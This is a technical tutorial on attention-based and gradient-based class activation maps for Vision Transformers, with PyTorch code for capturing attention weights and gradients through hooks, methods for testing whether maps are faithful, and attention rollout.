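# Attention-guided class activation maps for Vision Transformers

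## How a Vision Transformer classifies an image and what a heat map shows

A Vision Transformer is a neural network that classifies images. It cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and combines information across the vectors through attention, an operation in which each vector receives a weighted mixture of all of them. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which applies the transformer used in language processing to images with few changes. Until then, most image classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image.

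Either kind of network outputs a score for each class but no explanation. Researchers try to explain the scores with heat maps. To make one, they compute a number for each patch, arrange the numbers in a grid, and enlarge the grid to lay it over the image, with bright colours for large numbers. A class activation map is a heat map for one chosen class. The technique comes from convolutional networks, and attention-guided versions also use the transformer's attention weights. Viewers tend to assume that a bright patch drove the prediction, but whether they are right depends on how the numbers are computed.

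### From pixels to class scores

Take ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each side holds 224/16 = 14 patches, which makes 196 in all, and each patch consists of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix $E$ maps every patch to a vector of length 768, its patch token. In front of these the model places a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch and starts from the same learned values for every image. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so the model also adds a learned position embedding to each one:

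$$Z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; \dots;\; x_{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

The class token has index 0 and the patch tokens have indices 1 to 196. Twelve layers of identical build follow, each with its own learned weights. Layer $\ell$ computes

$$Z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(Z_{\ell-1})) + Z_{\ell-1}, \qquad Z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(Z'_\ell)) + Z'_\ell .$$

Layer normalisation (LN) brings the numbers within each token to a common scale. The MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Multi-head self-attention (MSA) is the only step that passes information between tokens. The added terms $Z_{\ell-1}$ and $Z'_\ell$ are residual connections, so each step adds an update to a token's existing content rather than replacing it.

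Inside MSA, twelve heads run in parallel. Write $X$ for the normalised tokens. One head multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices to get queries, keys and values, and then combines them:

$$Q = XW_Q,\quad K = XW_K,\quad V = XW_V$$

$$S = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{64}},\qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(S_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(S_{im})},\qquad O = AV$$

The entry $S_{ij}$ is an attention logit, the scaled dot product of token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key. The second formula is the softmax, which turns each row of logits into non-negative attention weights that sum to 1. Row $i$ of the output is $\sum_j A_{ij}V_j$, a weighted average of the value vectors. The layer concatenates the outputs of its twelve heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the tokens.

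After layer 12, the model normalises the class token to get a vector $y$ and computes a score $s_c = w_c \cdot y + b_c$ for every class $c$. ImageNet, the standard benchmark, has 1,000 classes. A final softmax over the classes converts the scores to probabilities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Shape in ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| $Z_\ell$ | all tokens after layer $\ell$ | 197 × 768 |
| $Q$, $K$, $V$ | queries, keys, values of one head | 197 × 64 each |
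| $S$ | attention logits of one head | 197 × 197 |
| $A$ | attention weights of one head | 197 × 197 |
| $O$ | output of one head | 197 × 64 |
| $y$ | class token that the classifier reads | 768 |
| $s$ | class scores | 1,000 |

Only the final formula depends on the class. Every earlier step is the same for "cat" and "dog", so the attention weights alone give the same map for all thousand classes. A class-specific map needs information beyond the attention weights.

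The classifier uses only the class token, token 0. In layer 12, therefore, only the class token's row of each attention matrix can affect the scores, because the other 196 rows update patch tokens that no later step uses. In earlier layers every row can matter, because a patch token that changes in layer 5 may pass its new content to the class token in layer 9. This holds for models with a class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained a version that averages the patch tokens instead, and it worked about as well after they adjusted the learning rate.

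### From a row of weights to a picture

Row 0 of $A$ holds 197 numbers, which are the class token's weight on itself followed by its weight on each of the 196 patches. The patch weights are in the order in which the model cut up the image, left to right and top to bottom, so they form a 14 by 14 grid. Patches 1 to 14 fill the top row, and patch 100 is in row 8, column 2. The model has twelve layers with twelve heads each, so it produces 144 such grids for a single image.

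The layout is for the viewer's convenience. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, stress that this reshaping does not imply any spatial structure inside the transformer. That is a fair warning about the architecture, but a trained model does encode some information about position. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that neighbouring patches end up with similar position embeddings, and that the embeddings show a row-and-column pattern. Without the embeddings, accuracy fell from about 64% to 61% in a quick ImageNet test with five training images per class.

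A more serious problem is that each patch token takes in information from other patches. Some heads in the lowest layers already draw on most of the image, and the average attention distance grows with depth. By the later layers, patch token 100 contains information from many patches, but its weight still appears only at row 8, column 2 of the grid.

The attention weight $A_{0j}$ only partly determines what the class token receives from patch $j$, because the head sums the weighted value vectors $A_{0j}V_j$. A patch with a weight of 0.30 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.03, while a patch with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.10. A heat map of the weights shows the first patch as six times brighter, even though it contributes less.

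The map is then enlarged to the size of the image, so that each of its 196 cells covers 16 by 16 pixels. Software usually does this by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells. The result looks smooth, and its edge may seem to follow an animal's back. That contour comes from the blending, since the model produced only one number per patch.

To choose colours, most code applies min-max scaling to the map $m$:

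$$m'_j = \frac{m_j - \min(m)}{\max(m) - \min(m)}$$

Scaling a heat map sets its smallest value to 0 and its largest to 1, whatever they were before. Suppose a head spreads its weight almost evenly, with patch weights between 0.0050 and 0.0052 (a perfectly even spread would give each token 1/197, or about 0.0051). After scaling, its map runs from dark to bright, just like the map from a head that puts 0.60 of its weight on one patch. Brightness is therefore comparable between images, heads or classes only if their maps were scaled together.

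A heat map can also lose the sign of a patch's relevance. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 13 heat-map methods, takes the absolute value of every map before scaling it to the range from 0 to 1, so that its tests compare where the relevance lies and ignore how large it is. This is a sensible way to rank methods with very different output scales, but on the finished map, a patch that counted strongly against the class looks the same as one that counted strongly for it.

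### Gradients, CAM and Grad-CAM

The gradient of a class score with respect to a number inside the model is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others in the same layer stay fixed. If the gradient of the cat score with respect to one activation is 2, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. If the gradient is −2, the score falls by about 0.02. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the gradients for all internal numbers in one backward pass from the chosen score. Different class scores generally give different gradients, which is why gradients can make a map class-specific. Gradients describe only the effect of small changes around the current values. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that a derivative measures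 which change would make the image more or less car-like, not which parts of the image are evidence for a car.

Class activation mapping, or CAM, did not need gradients at all. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, each a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern, or channel, responds at each position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that add up each final feature map $F^k$ over all positions and then take a weighted sum over channels. The order of the two sums can be swapped:

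$$s_c = \sum_k w^c_k \sum_{i,j} F^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w^c_k F^k_{ij}}_{M^c_{ij}}$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map. Because Zhou and colleagues set the bias term to zero, its entries sum to the class score, and each entry is that position's share of the score. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. The method restricts the network's architecture. Popular networks of the time had further layers between the feature maps and the scores, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

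Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, lifted the restriction by replacing the weights $w^c_k$ with averaged gradients. For a layer whose feature maps have $n$ positions:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}, \qquad M^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k F^k\Big)$$

Here $s_c$ is the score before the final softmax, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, which keeps only the positions that support the class. In a CAM-type network, the derivative of $s_c$ with respect to $F^k_{ij}$ is $w^c_k$ at every position, so the average is also $w^c_k$ and Grad-CAM reproduces CAM apart from the ReLU. In any other network, $\alpha^c_k$ is a linear approximation to the later layers, and the map no longer sums to the score. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM marked only the cat for "tiger cat" and only the dog for "boxer". Guided backpropagation,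 an older method that draws pixel-level gradients, gave nearly the same picture for both classes.

A class-specific map that highlights the right object is not evidence that the network predicted that class. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and gave the two animals almost none. The maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the right animals, which the researchers regard as a sign of robustness.

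The Grad-CAM formula assumes a feature map with height and width, in which each position still describes its own part of the image and each channel stands for a recognisable pattern, so that one weight per channel is enough. Convolutional networks have such a map by construction, but a transformer has no single equivalent. Wall and colleagues list patch tokens, attention weights, attention outputs and MLP outputs among the candidates, and each choice gives the heat map a different mathematical meaning. In a model with a class token, the final patch tokens receive no gradient because the classifier doesn't use them, so even this obvious counterpart of the last convolutional layer fails. Anyone who applies Grad-CAM to a Vision Transformer therefore has to choose a layer, a tensor and a way to map the result back to the image grid.

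### Faithful maps, plausible maps and how to test them

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that papers on explanation often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A plausible heat map marks what a person would expect, usually the object, and a faithful one marks what the model's output depends on. A map can be both, but neither quality guarantees the other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues were judging plausibility when they looked at example maps and concluded that their model attends to regions "semantically relevant for classification".

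Samek and colleagues compare two heat maps for a handwritten "3". One covers the whole digit, and the other marks the horizontal bar and the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke. The first map looks right but explains little, because the highlighted pixels alone do not distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9.

A map can also be useful because it looks wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement supports the view that the imbalance caused the problem better than inspecting the maps could, because it came from changing the supposed cause.

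People cannot tell whether a heat map is faithful to a model's reasoning just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the map. They also expect every explanation to be an approximation, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes or no. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a similar situation six years later, with researchers assessing faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and reaching conclusions that can vary between tasks and models.

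Removal tests are the main proxy for images. They hide patches in the order in which a map ranks them and record how the output changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define two forms. In deletion, pixels disappear from the most important downwards while the tester plots the class probability, and a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a blurred copy and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is good. Samek and colleagues compare two removal orders for the same map, least relevant first (LeRF) and most relevant first (MoRF), and measure the area between the curves:

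$$\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(f\big(x^{(t)}_{\text{LeRF}}\big) - f\big(x^{(t)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the image after $t$ removals, $f$ is the class score, and the result is averaged over many images. A large area means the patches at the top of the ranking mattered much more to the output than those at the bottom. All these scores depend partly on what replaces the removed patches, since a masked image can contain shapes that the original did not.

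In an early comparison of this kind, Selvaraju and colleagues covered parts of 2,510 images one patch at a time, recorded how much the score changed, and correlated those changes with several kinds of map. Grad-CAM's rank correlation was 0.254, higher than the 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, but still weak.

Localisation tests compare a map with a human-drawn box or outline of the object. In the box version, the tester keeps the cells above a threshold (15% of the maximum for Grad-CAM, 20% for CAM), draws a box around the largest connected region, and typically counts a success if the two boxes' overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. The pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), checks only whether the map's brightest point lies on the named object, and accuracy is the share of points that do. Scores need a baseline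 for comparison, because always pointing at the centre of the image already scored 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC photographs and 27.7% on the more crowded COCO set.

These tests measure plausibility because a person drew the target. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, if a network recognises a car partly by the road it is on, a map that correctly marks the road gets a lower score for doing so.

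## Reading attention weights with forward hooks

Drawing a map from attention requires the attention weights from a running model, but common libraries do not return them by default. Most of this work is done in PyTorch, a framework that builds a neural network as a tree of modules, each with a `forward` method that turns inputs into outputs. ViT-B/16 is a module, as is each of its twelve layers, and each layer contains smaller modules for attention, normalisation and the MLP.

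A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls after a module runs. It lets you get an extra tensor (an array of numbers) out of a library's model without editing the library's source code. *FX feature extraction torchvision*, a PyTorch blog post that compares several methods, describes hooks as a move from writing source code to specifying outputs. The main example here is the ViT-B/16 in timm (PyTorch Image Models), a large library of pretrained image classifiers.

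### From registration to removal

The call `handle = module.register_forward_hook(hook)` attaches a function to one module and returns a handle. PyTorch then calls the hook every time `forward` has computed an output. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* describes the same behavior for the global variant, which covers all modules. The hook receives the module, a tuple of its inputs, and its output. `handle.remove()` removes the hook. Code that calls `module.forward(x)` instead of `module(x)` bypasses hooks.

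The hook's input tuple contains only positional arguments, so it is empty if a layer calls its attention module as `attention(query=x, key=x, value=x)`. Registering the hook with `with_kwargs=True`, available since PyTorch 2.0, also passes the keyword arguments to the hook. Setting `prepend=True` puts the hook ahead of those already on the module, and `always_call=True` runs it even if the module raises an exception.

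If the hook returns `None`, the model uses the original output. Any other return value replaces the output, which is useful in experiments that alter attention but is a bug in a hook meant only to read it. This bug is easy to introduce when saving a tensor with `lambda m, args, out: store.setdefault("a", out)`, because Python's `setdefault` also returns the stored value. That value is the correct output for the first image, but on the second image the hook returns the first image's tensor and the model continues with it.

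### Why the attention module's output is not enough

In outline, timm's attention module computes the following:

```python
q, k = self.q_norm(q), self.k_norm(k)      # q, k, v come from self.qkv
if self.fused_attn:
    out = F.scaled_dot_product_attention(q, k, v)
else:
    logits = (q * self.scale) @ k.transpose(-2, -1)
    weights = self.attn_drop(logits.softmax(dim=-1))
    out = weights @ v
return self.proj(out)                      # after joining the heads
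```

A hook on the attention module receives its return value, 197 vectors of length 768 that already mix the values of many tokens. Even a single head's output doesn't determine its attention weights, because each row of weights has 197 unknowns and the output gives only 64 equations for it, or 65 with the condition that the row sums to 1.

In the `else` branch the weights exist as a tensor, but timm normally takes the other branch, which calls `F.scaled_dot_product_attention`, PyTorch's fused attention. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, all attention implementations perform the same computation, but the basic one scales poorly because it holds the full attention matrix in memory. A fused routine such as FlashAttention-2 processes the matrix in small blocks in the processor's fast on-chip memory. A hook can't collect the complete matrix because it never exists as a tensor.

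The module `attn_drop` applies dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training. In the fused branch, timm reads the dropout rate from `attn_drop` but never calls the module, so a hook on it never runs. The dictionary meant to hold the weights stays empty, without any error.

### Routes to the weights in timm

The most direct route is to turn off fused attention and hook `attn_drop`:

```python
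import torch, timm

timm.layers.set_fused_attn(False)      # before building the model
model = timm.create_model("vit_base_patch16_224", pretrained=True).eval()
weights = {}

def save(i):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        weights[i] = output            # returns None, changes nothing
    return hook

handles = [b.attn.attn_drop.register_forward_hook(save(i))
           for i, b in enumerate(model.blocks)]

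scores = model(image)                  # image: 1 x 3 x 224 x 224
A = weights[11]                        # layer 12: 1 x 12 x 197 x 197
grids = A[0, :, 0, 1:].reshape(12, 14, 14)
```

`set_fused_attn(False)` only works if it is called before timm builds the model, because each attention module reads the setting once, when it is created. For an existing model, the user can set `b.attn.fused_attn = False` for every layer `b`. Setting the environment variable `TIMM_FUSED_ATTN=0` before the program starts also works. PyTorch versions before 2.0 lack the fused routine, so scripts written for them did not need these settings. Those versions may still be in use, since the release notes of *PyTorch Image Models* list PyTorch 1.13 as the oldest version tested in December 2025.

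Two other lines prevent less obvious mistakes. Calling `eval()` makes the dropout module pass the attention weights on unchanged. In training mode, a dropout rate above zero would set some weights to zero and scale up the rest. The outer function `save(i)` fixes the layer number for each hook. If the loop defined the hooks directly and they used the loop variable, all twelve would look up its value only when they ran, and could write to the same entry.

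Another route leaves fused attention on and recomputes the weights from the queries and keys. In a standard Vision Transformer, `q_norm` and `k_norm` do nothing, but timm still calls them, so hooks on them receive the queries and keys of all heads:

```python
qk, attn = {}, model.blocks[11].attn
h1 = attn.q_norm.register_forward_hook(lambda m, a, o: qk.update(q=o))
h2 = attn.k_norm.register_forward_hook(lambda m, a, o: qk.update(k=o))
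scores = model(image)
A = ((qk["q"] * attn.scale) @ qk["k"].transpose(-2, -1)).softmax(dim=-1)
```

The tutorial *Capture Activations and Attention Maps using PyTorch Hooks* recomputes the weights of a small timm model this way. It does the multiplication in a third hook on each layer's MLP, which always runs after attention. Older timm versions have no `q_norm` to hook. The recomputation must repeat everything the model does after `q_norm` and `k_norm` and before the softmax. In models with rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating the queries and keys, timm applies the rotation at this stage. The code above would leave it out and return plausible weights that the model never used. It would also leave out any attention mask, which blocks some pairs of tokens.

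Graph-based extraction avoids hooks. PyTorch's FX tool traces the model once and records each operation as a named node, including operations such as the softmax that are not modules. Torchvision, PyTorch's own library for images, builds on it:

```python
from torchvision.models.feature_extraction import create_feature_extractor

extract = create_feature_extractor(
    model, {"blocks.11.attn.softmax": "A", "head": "scores"})
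out = extract(image)                   # out["A"], out["scores"]
```

Torchvision numbers repeated operations within a module, according to PyTorch's *feature extraction* documentation. In timm's attention module, `matmul` is the product of queries and keys, and `matmul_1` is the product of attention weights and values. `get_graph_node_names` lists all the names. The softmax node exists only if fused attention was off during tracing, because the trace records only one of the two branches. Changing `fused_attn` afterwards does not change the extractor.

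Timm also has its own helper, `timm.utils.AttentionExtract`. It uses the graph with `method="fx"` and registers hooks with `method="hooks"`. It returns a dictionary of weights by layer and also needs fused attention turned off.

Hooks and node names depend on the library's internals, so a script should record which library version it uses. In March 2026, timm 1.0.26 changed how its attention modules handle masks. The hook on `attn_drop` still works because that module is still between the softmax and the product with the values. A `forward` method copied from an older version and edited would lack the new arguments.

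### Torchvision and Hugging Face

Torchvision's Vision Transformer relies on `nn.MultiheadAttention`, a general attention module in PyTorch that can return its weights. The surrounding layer turns this off. In Debian's *vision_transformer.py*, a copy of the torchvision 0.14.1 source, the layer calls the module with `need_weights=False` and discards the second return value. A hook that runs before the module can change the request:

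```python
def request(module, args, kwargs):
    kwargs.update(need_weights=True, average_attn_weights=False)
    return args, kwargs

for i, layer in enumerate(tv_model.encoder.layers):
    m = layer.self_attention
    handles.append(m.register_forward_pre_hook(request, with_kwargs=True))
    handles.append(m.register_forward_hook(
        lambda mod, args, out, i=i: weights.update({i: out[1]})))
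```

The first function is a forward pre-hook. According to Deepchecks, a pre-hook that changes the inputs must return both the positional and the keyword arguments. Without `average_attn_weights=False`, each layer returns one 197 by 197 matrix averaged over the twelve heads, because averaging is the default. Hooks on the submodules of `nn.MultiheadAttention` don't work. For example, it passes the parameters of `out_proj` to a function but never calls the module itself, so a hook on it never runs. Graph extraction can't find the softmax either, because FX treats the whole attention module as a single node.

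Hugging Face's Transformers library has an option for this purpose:

```python
from transformers import ViTForImageClassification

hf_model = ViTForImageClassification.from_pretrained(
    "google/vit-base-patch16-224", attn_implementation="eager")
out = hf_model(pixel_values=image, output_attentions=True)
A = out.attentions[11]                 # 1 x 12 x 197 x 197
```

"eager" selects the plain implementation instead of the default, PyTorch's fused routine, which Hugging Face calls SDPA. `hf_model.set_attn_implementation("eager")` switches a model that is already in memory. Some older scripts leave out this setting because the library used to switch automatically. According to the documentation in the code change *[`BERT`] Add support for sdpa (#28802)*, the library shows a warning and falls back to the slower implementation whenever a user sets `output_attentions=True`. In the documentation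 for version 5.12, an attention function may return the weights but does not have to, so it is safer to choose the implementation explicitly.

### Capturing gradients of the weights

Grad-CAM and similar methods need the gradient of a class score, and for attention this means its gradient with respect to every attention weight. While a model runs, PyTorch records which operations produced which tensors, and the backward pass follows this record from the score towards the input. With the hooks on `attn_drop` in place, one call is enough:

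```python
scores = model(image)                            # not under torch.no_grad()
A = [weights[i] for i in range(12)]
G = torch.autograd.grad(scores[0, 282], A)       # class 282: tiger cat
```

Each tensor in `G` has the same shape as the corresponding attention weights. Much existing code calls `scores[0, 282].backward()` instead. That call stores gradients for the model's parameters but discards those for intermediate results, including the attention weights, unless the user explicitly keeps them.

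A forward hook can call `output.retain_grad()` so that the gradient is available in `output.grad` after the backward pass. PyTorch adds to this attribute rather than overwriting it. If a backward pass for "tiger cat" is followed by one for "boxer" from the same forward pass, `output.grad` holds the sum of the two gradients, so the boxer map also includes the cat's gradient. Clearing `output.grad` between passes prevents this, as does using `torch.autograd.grad`, which returns new tensors each time. With either method, the first backward pass needs `retain_graph=True` if another follows.

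A tensor hook is an alternative. `output.register_hook(f)` makes PyTorch call `f` with the gradient as soon as the backward pass has computed it. `f` can then keep only the class token's row.

The third option is to call `register_full_backward_hook` on the `attn_drop` module. The hook receives two tuples, the gradients with respect to the module's inputs and outputs, and `grad_output[0]` is the gradient for the attention weights. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register module full backward hook* notes that the first tuple leaves out keyword arguments and that the module receives views of its input tensors (new references to the same memory). Code that modifies these tensors in place can therefore fail once the hook is registered. The backward pass also starts at the last layer, so a hook that appends gradients to a list puts layer 12 first. If another list holds the weights in forward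 order, pairing the two lists by position matches layer 1's weights with layer 12's gradients, and no error appears because the shapes agree. Storing both by layer number prevents this mismatch.

Many tutorials save `output.detach()`, including *Capture Activations and Attention Maps using PyTorch Hooks*, which also runs the model under `torch.inference_mode()`. A detached tensor has the same values but no link to the record of operations. This is fine for plotting the weights, and it saves memory because a linked tensor keeps the whole record in memory. Computing gradients requires the link, so the right time to detach is after the backward pass. `torch.autograd.grad` raises an error if it gets the detached copy. Setting `requires_grad=True` on the copy does not restore the link, and its `grad` is still `None` after `backward()`.

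The score can also have no gradient with respect to a tensor that nobody detached. This happens with weights recomputed from queries and keys, because the model never used them to produce the score. It also happens in torchvision, which uses `nn.MultiheadAttention`. That module multiplies the weights by the values first, then reshapes the weights to return them, so the score doesn't depend on the returned tensor.

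There is a way to get the gradients even with fused attention on. For one head, $O_i = \sum_j A_{ij}V_j$, so raising the weight $A_{ij}$ slightly moves the output $O_i$ in the direction of $V_j$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial O_i}\cdot V_j .$$

The joined outputs $O$ of all heads are the input to `attn.proj`, and the value vectors are the last third of the output of `attn.qkv`. Hooks can read both, and `torch.autograd.grad` supplies the gradient for $O$. In the formula, the attention gradient is positive if patch $j$'s value vector points in a direction that would raise the class score.

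| Route | Fused attention | Gradients of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| timm, hook on `attn_drop` | must be off | yes |
| timm, recomputed from `q_norm` and `k_norm` | can stay on | only through the formula for $O$ and $V$ |
| timm, graph extraction or `AttentionExtract` | must be off | yes |
| torchvision, `need_weights=True` | the option avoids it | not from the returned tensor |
| Transformers, `output_attentions=True` | off, through `"eager"` | yes |

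### Memory

For one image of 224 by 224 pixels, ViT-B/16 computes 12 × 12 × 197 × 197 = 5,588,496 attention weights, which take up 22.4 MB at 4 bytes each. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of tokens, and the number of tokens grows with the area of the image. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches, or 4,097 tokens with the class token. Its attention weights take up 9.7 GB, and their gradients take up another 9.7 GB.

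| Image side in pixels | Tokens | All attention weights | Class token's rows only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 197 | 22.4 MB | 0.11 MB |
| 384 | 577 | 192 MB | 0.33 MB |
| 512 | 1,025 | 605 MB | 0.59 MB |
| 1,024 | 4,097 | 9.7 GB | 2.4 MB |

Many maps use only the class token's row from each head, so a hook can store just that row with `output[:, :, 0].detach().clone()`. The `clone()` is needed because the slice alone is a view of the full matrix, which PyTorch cannot free while the view exists. With gradients switched off, the model then needs memory for only one layer's full weights at a time, about 0.8 GB for the largest image in the table. With gradients on, PyTorch holds all layers' weights for the backward pass, whatever the hook stores.

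Recomputation saves more memory because the softmax treats each row separately, so computing the class token's row takes only that token's query and all the keys. Replacing `qk["q"]` with `qk["q"][:, :, :1]` in the code above produces this row alone, and with fused attention on, the full matrix never takes up memory. Methods that combine whole attention matrices across layers cannot use this shortcut.

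### Checks for silent errors

Most of these mistakes still end in a picture. After min-max scaling, a map of the wrong tensor looks much like a map of the right one. A few lines of code catch the common cases. Here `baseline` holds the scores from a run before any hook was in place:

```python
assert len(weights) == 12
assert torch.allclose(A.sum(-1), torch.ones_like(A.sum(-1)), atol=1e-5)
assert torch.allclose(scores, baseline, atol=1e-3)
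gh, gw = model.patch_embed.grid_size
assert A.shape[-1] - model.num_prefix_tokens == gh * gw
```

The first line detects hooks that never ran. The second checks row sums to distinguish attention weights from logits and to detect active dropout or a softmax over the wrong axis. The third compares class scores and needs some tolerance because fused and plain attention round differently.

The PyTorch forum post *Using hook to get the gradient of attention map in nn.MultiheadAttention* shows why checking that each row of attention weights sums to 1 is not enough. It describes rewriting the module's attention routine in Python to get the gradients, which changed the model's predictions. The code multiplies queries by keys with the pattern `bhqw,bher->bhqr`, which mistakenly gives the shared dimension two different letters, `w` and `e`. PyTorch therefore sums each tensor over its own letter and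 multiplies the sums, so each logit is a product of two sums instead of a dot product. The same pattern, applied to weights and values, gives every token the plain sum of all value vectors. Every row of weights still sums to 1 because it comes from a softmax, so the error is visible only in the changed output.

Comparing scores cannot reveal errors in recomputed weights, because those weights do not feed back into the model. A better test is to multiply the recomputed weights by the values, join the heads, and compare the result with the actual input to `attn.proj`. A forgotten rotation or a missing scale factor will make the two differ. In models that classify from the class token, the last layer also provides an exact test for gradients. Only the class token's row can affect the scores, so the gradients in the other 196 rows of layer 12 must be zero.

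The check on the number of tokens guards against extra tokens, since some models have more than one. The distilled version of DeiT, a Vision Transformer that learns partly from another network's predictions, has two, for a total of 198 tokens. Gosthipaty and Paul (2022), in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, drop one or two tokens depending on the model and then test whether the remaining number is a perfect square. This works for square images. An image of 224 × 448 pixels has 14 × 28 = 392 patches and is wrongly rejected. One of 224 × 896 pixels has 14 × 56 = 784 patches, which passes as 28 × 28 and produces a scrambled map. Comparing the count with the model's own grid size avoids both problems, but checking the count can't detect a slice that starts in the wrong place. For example, `A[0, :, 0, :196]` has the right length, but it includes the class token's weight on itself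 and shifts every patch by one cell.

Hooks stay on a model until someone removes them. Running a notebook cell twice registers them twice, so a hook that appends to a list records 24 entries for a 12-layer model. A hook left in place also overwrites saved weights when the next image goes through the model, and it can keep gigabytes of old tensors in memory. Putting the model call in a `try` block and `for h in handles: h.remove()` in the `finally` block removes the hooks even after an error. Afterwards, `attn_drop._forward_hooks` should be empty in every layer.

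## Heat maps made from attention weights alone

The simplest heat maps use only the attention matrices that hooks have collected for an image. They need no gradients or class score, so a single forward pass is enough. The remaining choices are which matrices to use and how to combine them.

### The last layer's class-token row

The most common map takes the class token's row from the last layer and averages it over the heads:

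$$m_j = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} A^{(12,h)}_{0j}, \qquad j = 1,\dots,196$$

Layer 12 is the natural choice because it is the last layer where the class token collects information from the patches. The map omits the class token's weight on itself, so its entries sum to less than 1. Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) rescale them to sum to 1 in *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*.

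Averaging over heads discards information. Suppose one head puts all its weight on a dog's ear and another puts all its weight on a patch of grass. Their average is 0.5 on each, the same as if both heads had split their weight evenly between the ear and the grass. The two cases can produce very different updates, because each head has its own value vectors. Averaging also dilutes the weight of a focused head when the others are unfocused. If one head puts 0.60 on a patch while the other eleven spread their weight evenly over all patches, the average for that patch is only about 0.055. The average also counts every head equally, although the matrix that combines the heads' outputs may shrink some of them to almost nothing.

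A larger problem is that layer 12 is only one step of the model. Im and colleagues plotted the class token's weights in every layer of DeiT-Tiny, a small Vision Transformer, for a photograph of a polecat. The weights looked noisy in the early layers, concentrated on the animal in the middle layers, and shifted to parts of the background in the final layers. The researchers tentatively attribute this shift to the mixing of patch tokens across layers.

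The last-layer map also assumes that the class token's output is essentially a weighted average of patch tokens. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this on four sizes of DINOv2, a Vision Transformer trained without labels. The versions they used have register tokens, extra learned vectors that belong to no patch. They zeroed the last layer's attention to the registers, so that the class token's attention output came from the patches alone, and compared it with the normal output. The two outputs matched almost perfectly in the two smaller models but differed in the two larger ones. For one image in the largest model, their cosine similarity was −0.0092, so they were practically unrelated, even though the attention map looked clean. They found a similar mismatch in large models without registers, which they trace to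 the residual connection that carries the class token's earlier content past the last attention step.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to follow information from the input patches to the final class token through all layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed it for text models. They start from a simplified layer that contains only attention and the residual connection. With $\bar A_\ell$ for layer $\ell$'s attention weights averaged over heads, such a layer computes

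$$Z_\ell = Z_{\ell-1} + \bar A_\ell Z_{\ell-1} = (\bar A_\ell + I)\,Z_{\ell-1}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual path, on which every token keeps its own content. The rows of $\bar A_\ell + I$ sum to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them, and then multiply the layers together:

$$\tilde A_\ell = \tfrac12 \bar A_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \tilde A_{12}\,\tilde A_{11}\cdots \tilde A_1$$

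Row 0 of $R$, without its first entry, is the heat map. With the hooks on `attn_drop` from the previous section, the code is short:

```python
r = torch.zeros(197)
r[0] = 1.0                                 # start at the class token
for i in reversed(range(12)):              # layer 12 down to layer 1
    a = weights[i][0].detach().mean(0)     # average over heads
    r = 0.5 * r + 0.5 * (r @ a)
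heat = r[1:].reshape(14, 14)
```

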